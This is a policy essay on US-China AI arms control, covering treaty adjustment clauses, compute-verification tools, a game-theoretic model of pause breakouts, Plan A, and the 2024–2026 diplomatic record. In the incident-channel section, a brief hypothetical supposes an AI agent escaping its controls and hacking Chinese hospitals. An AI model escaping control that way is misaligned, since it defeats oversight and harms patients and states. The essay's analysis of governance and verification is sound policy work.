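If a treaty tightened the limit automatically unless the parties agreed otherwise, a state that wanted a looser limit would have to persuade its rival. Similarly, under the Iran nuclear deal, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to continue sanctions relief. But governments would argue about the schedule of reductions before they signed, and a country that expected to want larger training runs might never accept a default that worked against it.

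### Getting to the draft in stages

Although the MIRI draft is comprehensive, Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt it all at once. They describe six possible stages as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration that included a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would also start tracking chips and researching verification.

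In the second stage, they would open secure channels between officials, confidentially brief each other every year on their most consequential AI systems, and give notice of large training runs. In the third, they would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. The full treaty would take effect in the fourth stage, and the last two would be for learning how to build superintelligence safely and then building it.

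MIRI's *Summary* suggests that a crisis, a near miss or growing public support could make governments act suddenly. The stages have no dates, and every year spent on the early ones would make the draft's original thresholds less strict. Negotiators could choose new numbers just before signing, so the design would still be usable, but the spread of chips and knowledge during the delay would be harder to reverse.

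### What flexibility costs

A limit that governments can easily lower may also be easy to raise. If a company or a military wanted a larger training run, officials could face pressure at every meeting to raise the ceiling. Scher and colleagues count the need for consensus as protection against this, though it also makes their treaty slow to tighten. Negotiators could make tightening easier than loosening by letting the technical body lower a ceiling on its own authority while requiring both governments to agree before raising it, although a country that feared losing its advantage would object.

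When limits are easy to change, states can also reopen settled bargains. The voting rule in the Montreal Protocol was itself part of a bargain. At first, the states voting for an adjustment had to account for at least half of the members' total consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, which favoured large users. A 1990 amendment replaced this requirement with the separate majorities for developing and other countries (UNEP). If the United States and China traded a compute ceiling for concessions on export controls or access to chips, either could use a technical update to ask for more, as Russia did over the chemical lists.

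Legislatures object for a different reason. If the US Senate approved a treaty with an adjustment clause, it would be consenting to limits that nobody had yet chosen. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's members on exemptions for a pesticide were political commitments that American courts could not enforce. It warned that letting an international body make American law would raise constitutional problems.

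A legislature could protect itself by approving a range in advance. The Senate might consent to any ceiling between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and require a new vote outside that range. If the ceiling fell sixfold a year, it would drop from the top of the range to the bottom in about two years and seven months. A wider range would last longer, but senators would know less about what they were approving. A formula that lowered the ceiling on fixed dates would be clearer, since senators could see the whole schedule before voting.

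### How much of the lock-in argument is left

The prospect of better algorithms is a good reason to reject a treaty that sets one fixed limit with no way to lower it, but it doesn't justify rejecting every binding treaty. Members of the Montreal Protocol repeatedly tightened binding limits within ten months of deciding to, and automatic reductions would need no new decision.

The argument is much stronger when the parties need to limit something new. A clause for adjusting the limit on training compute would not help if most progress came from a method that used little compute. For this reason, the MIRI draft gives its technical body wide power to redefine restricted research, but that power is subject to the same two vetoes.

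It is also stronger between rivals than these precedents suggest. Countries gave up CFCs as industry developed substitutes, and adding Novichok to a list did not require any country to give up a weapon it admitted having. The United States and China would be tightening a limit on a technology that both still wanted. A well-written clause can bring a tighter limit into effect within a few months of their decision, but they would still have to decide to tighten it.

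## Whether step-by-step diplomacy can finish in time

An adjustment clause helps only governments that have already signed a treaty, and governments that negotiate one step at a time may sign too late. The superpowers took thirty years to get from the Geneva conference of 1958 to the first INF inspections. *AI 2040*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, says companies will probably build AI smarter than humans within the next 1 to 10 years. If AI talks moved as slowly as the nuclear ones, diplomats would still be on the early steps when that happened.

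Waiting may also make the later steps harder. As algorithms improve, smaller clusters can train dangerous models, so inspectors have more places to watch. Companies install more chips every month that someone would have to trace. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that efforts to keep AI under control are short of time, not of chips, energy or money.

Much depends on whether smarter-than-human AI arrives near the early or late end of the forecast. If it is a year away, neither step-by-step diplomacy nor a grand bargain could produce well-tested verification tools in time. If it is ten years away, governments could complete several steps, provided they started soon. The case against waiting is strongest if it arrives between those dates, because the order in which governments act would then determine whether they finish.

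### What inspectors would have to establish

Suppose two countries agree on rules for their largest AI projects. Baker and colleagues divide the job of checking compliance into four parts. A country could cheat by exploiting a gap in any one of them. Inspectors must confirm that a country's chips did the work it declared, and that the resulting models have the properties it claims, such as a low score on a test of weapons knowledge. They must also confirm that known data centres have no unexplained activity, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

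Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Three rely on technology: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Each layer could check compliance by itself if fully built, and several together would cover one another's weak points.

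*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers much of the same material and adds rough development times. The table combines the two reports.

| Tool | What it checks | Readiness and expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras in data centres | Whether declared chips stay where they are supposed to be | Could start at once, given access |
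| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Any claim, including that no secret site exists | Little preparation; success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| National intelligence | Any claim, including that no secret site exists | Already possible without an agreement; hard for third parties to confirm |
| Limits on data links between groups of chips | Whether separate groups could train one model together | Probably minor changes to existing technology, plus access |
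| Network taps and secure processors attached to chips | Whether the chips did the declared work | Under two years to design and test one version; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether the declared work accounts for all the activity | Unsolved technical problems; no date given |
| Security features inside chips | What the chips computed and where they are | Simple versions are common; versions that could resist a state need more research and perhaps new chips |
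| Sealed computing environments for testing models | Whether the tested model is the one in use | Minimal versions expected soon; may not resist a state |

The power sensors show why the technical tools are hard to build. A meter can show roughly how hard a data centre's chips are working. Inspectors would compare the reading with the work the owner declared, then re-run a sample of that work to check the results. They would need a separate cluster that both governments believed would not leak the models and code. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order." The owner might also write code to fool the check, and researchers have yet to develop reliable tests for that.

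Scher and Thiergart think most of the tools they describe need years of research before they can be used. They estimate under two years for a secure processor that engineers could add to existing chips. It would sit beside the chip in a tamper-proof enclosure and compare what was in the chip's memory with the declared work.

That report is dated November 2024, so a project begun then could have finished by now. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* still put the necessary monitoring technology one to two years away. In December, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judged in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the tools were not ready to deploy. The two years of development begin only when someone funds the work, so the tools get no closer until then.

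### What could start now

Several checks require access but no new technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips, install cameras to make sure no one removed any, and question staff. They could also limit the data links between groups of chips, which would let a company run finished models but make it hard to combine the groups for training. Each government could also protect whistleblowers under its own law before any foreign inspector arrived.

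AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* makes the most confident case for relying on such methods, arguing that inspectors with access to the records, staff and hardware would make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. This is persuasive for a large run at a site inspectors can enter, but less so for a secret site run by a few loyal people, which is why Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of the personnel methods unclear. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracing chips from the factory to searching for hidden buildings, because few companies make advanced chips and a secret project could spread its training over many small sites.

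The missing tools therefore mainly limit what kind of agreement is practical today, rather than ruling one out. David points out that a pause on training signed now would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites checking that they stayed off. Better tools would let the data centres turn back on. A shutdown is easier to check than a limit because any heavy use of the chips would be suspicious. The INF Treaty's complete ban on a class of missiles had the same advantage. But a shutdown would also stop the commercial services that run on the same chips, and few governments would accept that without an emergency.

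*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, also presents these three approaches: oversight by people, technical proof and changes to the computing infrastructure. The researchers write that the mechanisms vary in maturity and still need testing with companies and public authorities. Researchers from both countries can therefore agree on the list of options, but their agreement does not commit either government to any of them.

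### Why a pause can become harder to hold

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model to study how long a verified pause between two AI powers could last. In the model, the leader is six months ahead, and both powers pause when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. They stop improving their AI models but continue safety research and keep installing chips, with total computing power doubling every six months.

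The follower could secretly resume work and try to overtake the leader's frozen models. At the start of the pause this would take 12 months, twice its lag, because the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress by picking up the leader's methods, and it has fewer left to pick up as it catches up with a leader who has stopped. A follower that cheated later would have more chips, so it would need only 8.6 months after a year of the pause and 5.7 after two. Neither country's declared models would have improved, so the visible gap would stay the same while the time available to respond shrank.

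Gan then asks when a country gains by cheating. Each country gets 2.5 (*C*) if both keep the pause and 1.0 (*R*) if both race. If one breaks out and its rival fails to respond, the first gets 3.2 (*T*) and the rival gets 0.6. If the rival detects the breakout in time, it restarts its own programme and both get *R*.

Let *m* be the average number of times a month that inspectors would find a breakout in progress, and *w* the response window in months. The chance of finding it in time is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). The cheat's average payoff is 3.2 multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, plus 1.0 multiplied by the chance of being found. For honesty to be at least as good, the chance of escape must be no more than 1.5/2.2, or 68 percent. Taking logarithms gives the minimum monitoring that deters a breakout:

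*m* ≥ *ξ*/*w*, where *ξ* = ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)] = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383

Here *ξ* measures the temptation to cheat. With a 12-month window, the minimum rate is 0.032 findings a month, or about one every 31 months. In the example of states A and B, B needed an even chance of catching A in time. A 32 percent chance is enough in this case because cheating adds only 0.7 to what a country gets from the pause, while a country that is caught loses 1.5.

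Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will pay more for it than it gains by avoiding the race. If each unit of *m* costs each country *η*, the maximum both will accept is:

*m* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/*η* = 1.5/27 = 0.056

The minimum rises as the window shrinks, while the maximum stays constant. The two are equal when *w* is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length at month 18.9 of the pause.

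| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but the pause would be worth less to each country than the race, which is worth 1.0, so both would rather let the agreement end.

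Deterrence in this sense is weaker than most governments would want. It makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Even with the most monitoring that both countries will pay for, a breakout at the start of the pause would have a 51 percent chance of success. Holding that chance to 10 percent would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause. A government that sees a successful breakout as a disaster would need cheaper monitoring or much larger expected gains from the pause.

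### How the date changes

Gan varies the assumptions one at a time. The table shows how long the response window is at the start, how long it must be for the agreement to hold, and the last month in which the agreement holds.

| Case | Window at the start (months) | Window needed (months) | Last month the pause holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 12.0 | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 12.0 | 3.45 | 31.8 |
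| Monitoring costs twice as much | 12.0 | 13.79 | Never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 12.0 | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Follower does three times as much of its own research | 7.6 | 6.89 | 2.5 |
| Follower has the leader's compute | 4.4 | 6.89 | Never starts |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 12.0 | 5.44 | 25.5 |

The model stops applying at 31.8 months because, by then, the planned 36-month pause would end before a breakout could succeed.

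The results for stronger followers matter most for the United States and China. In the main example, the follower's own research is only what 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would produce, so it depends on the leader for most of its progress. A follower that does more of its own research keeps progressing after the leader stops. If it had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement could start at the main example's monitoring cost, but one could at half that cost, because the window needed would fall to 3.45 months. Cheaper verification can therefore determine whether close rivals reach an agreement.

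Matched safety research means that the follower promises to do as much safety work as the leader, and inspectors check that promise too. In Gan's simulations, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying this reduction to the game lowers the cooperative risk from 10 to 6.8 percent and raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6. The pause becomes slightly more attractive and cheating slightly less so, which extends the pause by more than six months. Checking the safety work would add to the cost of monitoring, but the requirement would still extend the pause if that cost rose by less than 27 percent.

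The date also depends on how fast computing power grows. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the last supportable month would fall from 18.9 to 10.9. In Gan's equations the window shrinks only because the follower's research capacity keeps growing, so a pause that also froze the number and power of chips should keep the window from closing. Gan does not work out that case, and countries would give up far more by freezing their chips than by pausing training.

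### When an agreement could come too early

The main example assumes that a race carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe. Gan also tries the much higher risks from the simulations, in which racing from the start carries an 80 percent risk and a completed 36-month pause carries 2.3 percent. With these figures, the agreement cannot hold during the first six months, even though the greater danger of racing might be expected to strengthen it.

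Deterring cheating depends on a threat to resume racing. If a race would probably destroy both countries, a government that caught its rival cheating would do better to keep waiting. Restarting would recover a half share of control over the future, which the government values at 2, but it would have only a 20 percent chance of surviving. The expected value is therefore 0.4, less than the extra development cost of 0.6. The rival knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from cheating.

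Safety research during the pause gradually makes a later race more survivable, so the threat to race becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4, when the shrinking window ends it. Governments could presumably start with a credible threat if they built up the same safety knowledge before pausing, though this is an inference.

A lower risk of catastrophe does not solve the problem. When Gan sets the risk from unrestrained development at 25 percent, the threat to restart development is credible from the first day, but the countries gain so little from pausing that they will pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1. If monitoring cost half as much, they would pay for enough of it until month 5.3.

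### What Gan's clock can tell negotiators

These dates are illustrative. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and writes that the values for survival and control are not based on evidence. Several other inputs come from the AI Futures Project, including the follower's six-month lag, its 12-month catch-up time and the 75 percent risk of catastrophe from unrestrained development. The model therefore does not independently support that group's views about how little time is left.

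The main example also treats being overtaken, even briefly, as decisive. In the simulation, a follower that broke out at the start and went unanswered for 36 months would pass the leader's frozen models, but the leader would still reach the final level first, at month 39.6. If only the final level mattered, the breakout would fail. Inspectors in the model also never raise a false alarm, and the only burden of monitoring is the resources it uses. The model leaves out the transparency-security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, which would make each inspection a greater burden on the country receiving it.

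The clock starts when both countries pause, so any conclusion about delay before they sign is an inference. One of Gan's simulations suggests that such delay shortens the response window less than a pause of the same length, because a leader that keeps moving is harder to catch. When both countries race through the 18 months from automated machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, the follower's catch-up time never drops below 9.9 months, compared with 7.1 months after an 18-month pause.

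But racing is also dangerous, and in the simulations about three-quarters of the leader's risk falls in the last three months, when models are most capable and improving fastest. On these assumptions, an extra year of negotiation would add relatively little risk early in the race but could be catastrophic near the end, and negotiators would have trouble knowing how close the end was.

The model also leaves out trust. Each country's payoffs are fixed and known, so neither side can learn anything about the other from earlier agreements. Gan notes that repeated renewals could make cooperation easier, since each side would have more to lose. Someone who believes that small steps build trust could accept the model's math and still argue for starting with small steps.

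### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A is the most detailed attempt to put dates on a deal between Washington and Beijing. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues present it as a recommendation, not a prediction, in their announcement of *AI 2040* (2026). In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without government action, but the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They let AI advance at a controlled pace, pause in 2035 when it reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

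Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote some of the plan's text, explains how the two governments would enforce it without trusting each other. They would take joint control of the supply of new chips, which only a few factories can make. They would trace existing chips through sales records and the huge power demands of data centres, then move nearly all of these chips to licensed sites where each country could audit the other. Both countries would raise a shared limit on AI capability at the same time, and all AI research would be public.

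Plan A estimates that the two countries could find about 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's follower needs 12 months or less, but the two figures aren't comparable. Gan assumes that the follower can run its whole research programme in secret, while Plan A assumes that inspectors have limited the cheating country to the few chips they haven't found.

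The size of that remainder is uncertain. According to an estimate quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a Chinese effort that began diverting chips a year before the deal could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without leaving unambiguous evidence. This is an 80 percent interval and assumes that the United States carries out the policies competently. The post itself says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

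Gan's condition would be hard to meet during a five-year pause. Extending the main example's equations beyond 36 months suggests that the window would become too short soon after month 36, even if monitoring cost half as much. But Plan A's pause would follow six years of joint inspections, which might have reduced the cost of monitoring to well below half. The pause would also begin with more advanced AI, so Gan's numbers do not apply directly.

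Plan A also allows computing power to keep growing while holding back algorithms, on the theory that a secret project can copy published methods but not chips. Tom Davidson has criticized this as piling up "dry tinder," because countries could quickly redirect the hardware to dangerous research if the deal broke down. The same process shortens the response window in Gan's model. The post raises the possibility of mainly limiting compute instead, which might also be easier to enforce.

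The harder objection is political. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that Plan A wins over China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that kept the American lead would look to Beijing like containment, and no inspection system can settle which country should end up ahead. According to Gan's results, letting a rival catch up also leaves each side less time to respond if the other cheats.

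Advocates of Plan A disagree with critics less about starting early than about when governments will be willing to sign. One writer, replying in the discussion of the post, argues that a deal becomes more politically viable as the effects of AI become harder to ignore, but that secret projects become much more worrying if the deal starts after AI has begun to automate its own research. The writer thinks signing one year before that point, as in the scenario, would be good and signing well before it would be better. If both claims are right, the period when governments are willing to sign and inspectors are still able to find secret projects may be short, and the amount of work finished before it begins matters most.

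### Verification research as a first step

Governments can do much of that work before they agree on any limit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that near-term research and policy can improve the prospects for later agreements by reducing costs and security concerns. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* lists developing verification technology faster among policies that would be cheap or useful even if AI never automated its own research. Shih and colleagues want both countries to be able to trust such research.

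Advocates of sequencing and advocates of urgency both want work on the tools and the treaty to overlap. Suppose, for illustration, that developing the tools takes two years, testing them takes one and negotiating a treaty takes two. Done one after another, the steps take five years. If diplomats negotiate while engineers build and test, they take three. Five years would be too slow under many forecasts, and the extra two years come from waiting to negotiate until the tools have been tested.

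Research done before signing lowers what Gan calls *η*, the cost of monitoring. Halving that cost made an otherwise impossible agreement possible between rivals with equal computing power. Scher and Thiergart list other work that has to start early because it can't be sped up later, including tracking existing chips, building data centres that both sides trust, and protecting models from theft. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is an encouraging precedent because new verification rules followed within about two years.

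Joint research has weaknesses as a first step, however. It reveals little about intentions, because a country that planned to cheat would also want to take part, if only to learn how to defeat the devices. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that governments should weigh the risks of such cooperation against the benefits. Unfinished research also gives a government that dislikes limits a respectable reason to keep waiting. Even finished research may not lead to a limit, just as better seismology did not lead to a full test ban.

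Early steps also differ in how much time they save. A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but after five years with one, the United States and China would still have to invent a way to count each other's training runs. If their engineers spent those years trying to break the same network tap, negotiators would know what it could detect and what each side would have to reveal to use it.

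## What the United States and China have agreed on AI so far

The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Their leaders have also agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons and, according to the US government, to take other major military actions. None of these commitments is legally binding or limits what either country may build.

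| Date | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 14, 2024 | Officials in Geneva | An exchange of views |
| November 16, 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | A statement on human control of nuclear weapons |
| May 13–15, 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | No AI commitment in the White House's list of results |
| September 2026 | Trade talks, then Xi's state visit to Washington | A dialogue and a promise to set up an incident channel |
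| November 19, 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | An understanding on military AI, which only the American side has described |

### Geneva and Lima in 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their officials would meet to discuss AI. The officials met in Geneva for one day the following May. According to the White House, the two sides compared their approaches to AI safety, and the Americans raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side protested against American restrictions on its AI industry. The delegations issued no joint statement, and they never met again.

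One reason was that the delegations were poorly matched. The Americans came prepared for a technical discussion of what advanced systems might do. A Foreign Ministry official responsible for relations with North America led the Chinese side. China's main grievance in that relationship was the American export controls on chips, which American officials had said beforehand were not up for negotiation. Each side therefore wanted to discuss something the other would not. More Chinese engineers might have made the day more useful, but the dispute over chips would have remained.

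In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. It was their first joint statement of this kind, although the United States had made a similar promise on its own in 2022. Neither country can inspect the other's command system to verify compliance. The statement is also weak evidence of either government's intentions, since even a government racing to build the most powerful AI would not want a machine to start a nuclear war.

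Biden left office two months later, and the next formal AI talks took place 28 months after Geneva. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, a compute ceiling agreed at Geneva would have allowed about 65 times as much effective compute by the time of those talks.

### From Beijing to Washington in 2026

Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced many economic results. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft, soybeans, beef and rare earths, and announces a new Board of Trade and Board of Investment. It doesn't mention AI. In DigiChina's forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists in science and technology saw only uncertain promise in the new channels for consultation.

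A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai was more positive, crediting the visit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue" and calling the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. The two readings are compatible because the visit gave officials a schedule of further summits and a working relationship on trade, and both later came to include AI.

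In early September, Reuters reported that the two governments were preparing AI talks under the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The Chinese-language news site 华侨网 carried the report in *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？外交部回应* (2026), which said these would be the first formal AI talks of Trump's second term. They took place later that month as part of the eighth round of trade consultations. China's Commerce Ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), called them the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism.

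Xi then visited Washington from September 23 to 25. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text of the results. In the seventh item, the two countries establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and agree to set up a channel for AI incidents.

The American text is almost the same as the Chinese one, as the passages quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. But the White House expected the next exchange "by November" and Beijing expected it "in November", so an October meeting would have satisfied only the American version. The White House also called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and said both leaders had agreed to use that term, though the Chinese text still refers to AI. The different terms do no harm in a promise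 to talk, but negotiators setting a limit on AI would have to agree on what it covered.

Both governments committed only to talking and setting up the line. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On Kratsios's view, even a successful dialogue would not lead to a treaty.

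### Whether the November dialogue took place

On October 8 a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry's spokeswoman referred the question to the responsible department, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side in Geneva, so responsibility for the subject appears to have moved to another department.

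On November 10, two American cabinet members described the talks differently. Bessent said in New York that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters there had been technical-level conversations but "we don't have anything to announce". IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) quotes him calling the talks a work in progress.

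Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 for about an hour. Neither government is known to have reported a separate session of the AI dialogue that month. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the session. The dialogue had produced no published result by early December.

The summit produced an understanding on military AI, which the public knows of mainly from Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes a television interview in which he described the commitment in several ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and "no major military operation" should start without a human.

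These are different rules. A ship's defence system that automatically fires at incoming missiles would break the rule on "any military decisions" but probably not the rule on major operations. If a commander launched a thousand drones and let them choose their own targets, a human would have started the operation, but software would make every decision to kill.

The Chinese account does not show which version Xi accepted. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate on AI security risks and keep AI under human control. The account mentions no agreement on military decisions. Bessent may still be right, because such summaries leave a lot out, but in Lima both governments had put the same commitment in writing. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported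 on November 28 that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

### What the incident channel still lacks

The incident channel is the most practical result so far, but it is still mostly a plan. The White House did not define an incident. In September the Americans had proposed alerts for incidents that threatened national security, and Bessent has said that each government should be able to alert the other quickly if a model from its own country causes serious trouble. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

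Suppose an AI agent run by an American company escapes its controls and breaks into the computers of Chinese hospitals. The company would probably notice first, so it would need a reason to tell the US government quickly. An American official would then have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report to China. Someone in Beijing would have to be on duty, understand the message and be able to reach whoever was considering retaliation. Chinese officials would also want to know what they could ask for, such as the technical details needed to stop the agent. The two governments have not published an answer to any of these problems.

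The alert threshold is hard to set. If American companies had 1,000 security incidents a year involving AI, and five could look like a deliberate attack, reporting all 1,000 would send Beijing almost three alerts a day, and it might overlook the important ones. If Washington waited until it was sure an incident had done serious harm in China, the warning could arrive after China had responded. A sensible rule would depend less on the damage than on whether the other side might mistake the incident for an attack, but officials would have to judge that with little information.

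Governments may also hesitate to use the channel because a useful warning would reveal that an American or Chinese laboratory had lost control of a model, and perhaps which weakness the model had exploited. This is the same transparency-security trade-off, but the government has to decide within hours. It might keep quiet and hope to contain the problem. An agreement not to use warnings as grounds for sanctions or blame could help, but it would be hard to keep if people had died.

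A communication line helps only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, according to the Pentagon. In September 2026 the two militaries agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The two governments have not publicly explained how the memorandum would fit with the AI channel, so it is unclear which line officials would use if an AI-guided drone hit a ship.

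Closing these gaps doesn't require new technology. American and Soviet officials specified the equipment and cable routes for their hotline in the 1963 agreement. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. The two governments could begin with regular test messages and a joint exercise based on an invented incident. The exercise would also show them where their definitions differed, without either having to disclose a real failure.

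### Whether each step prepared the next

The steps taken in 2024 did little to prepare for those of 2026. The Geneva talks had no second session, and the Lima statement dealt with nuclear command, which the two governments could have discussed without them. Trump's officials took up AI through trade negotiators. Individual officials on both sides may have remembered what their counterparts cared about, but neither government built on an institution from 2024.

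There is better evidence of preparation within 2026. The May summit led to Xi's visit to Washington, the trade consultations provided a forum for discussing AI, and the September agreement put AI on the agenda for November. Bessent's agenda for the dialogue included human judgement, and ten days after describing it he announced an understanding on that subject. But leaders who meet three times in a year tend to agree on something each time, so a series of summits can look like a sequence even if no agreement depends on the one before.

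The Board of Trade is a useful comparison for the AI dialogue because the same two governments created it in the same year. They announced it in May. It began operating in September, according to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), and held its first meeting by video on November 13. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that a working group on agriculture was due to follow. The AI dialogue has no comparable public record of meetings or working groups. Washington and Beijing can therefore organize quickly when both want a result, though tariffs on farm goods are much less sensitive than AI.

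Running AI talks through the trade negotiators also exposes the talks to trade disputes. If the current trade truce, which lasts until January 10, 2027, collapses, the AI dialogue could lose its meetings even if neither side has changed its mind about AI. The two governments have not made a package deal, but sharing negotiators and a calendar creates some of the same risk. The next chance to advance the AI dialogue is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year.

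The two and a half years since May 2024 are too short a period to judge whether sequenced diplomacy can work for AI. After the 1958 Geneva conference on nuclear testing, the superpowers took about five years to agree on a partial test ban. The period since May 2024 also spans two American administrations with different aims. Neither the United States nor China has yet accepted a step that would require it to give something up, such as notifying the other of large training runs, but the record so far doesn't show whether they are still preparing to accept one or have no intention of doing so.

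### The dispute over trading chips for safety

China has wanted relief from chip controls since at least the Geneva talks, and the United States wants Chinese developers to take more care with dangerous models. Chips are easy to count and can be delivered in batches, so the United States could release some each time inspectors confirmed that China had taken a step. Iran similarly received its main sanctions relief only after the IAEA had verified its nuclear cuts.

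Singer is among those who reject the trade, and there are good reasons to be wary of it. If China abandoned a safety promise, the United States could not take back chips already in Chinese data centres. Offering chips for safety measures could also encourage Beijing to hold back measures it would otherwise have taken for its own protection. And more chips would make China a stronger follower, which in Gan's model gives the leader less time to respond to cheating, so the trade might make the agreement harder to keep.

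The value of the offer is also uncertain. Bessent, who had reason to present the export controls as a success, said in November that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, and that Chinese companies had placed few orders while China built up its own supply. If Beijing is determined to make its own chips, it may not give up much for American ones. But the H200 is a second-tier chip, and Chinese companies may still want the best ones, which Washington will not sell.

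For now, American policy is moving away from any such trade. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI, but analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new curbs as a test of the wider détente. It is doubtful that Beijing will keep the two subjects separate, since it brought up the chip controls at the very first meeting.

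### What analysts want from the talks

Current American policy is close to the combination of dialogue and maximum pressure associated with the Council on Foreign Relations. The reasoning is that talks require few concessions, and a larger lead would let the United States slow down later without falling behind. Bessent made a similar argument when he called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. But China has little reason to accept limits while it is behind and the United States is trying to keep it there. Pressure also gives China more reason to develop its own chips, which would eventually make the pressure less effective.

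Opponents of all AI arms control, including the National Institute for Public Policy, would accept talks at most. Dodge and Hochberg object that limits could not be verified and would favour China, but these objections do not apply to anything the two countries have agreed so far. An incident channel restricts no one's research, so a government could share all their doubts about verification and still want the channel to work.

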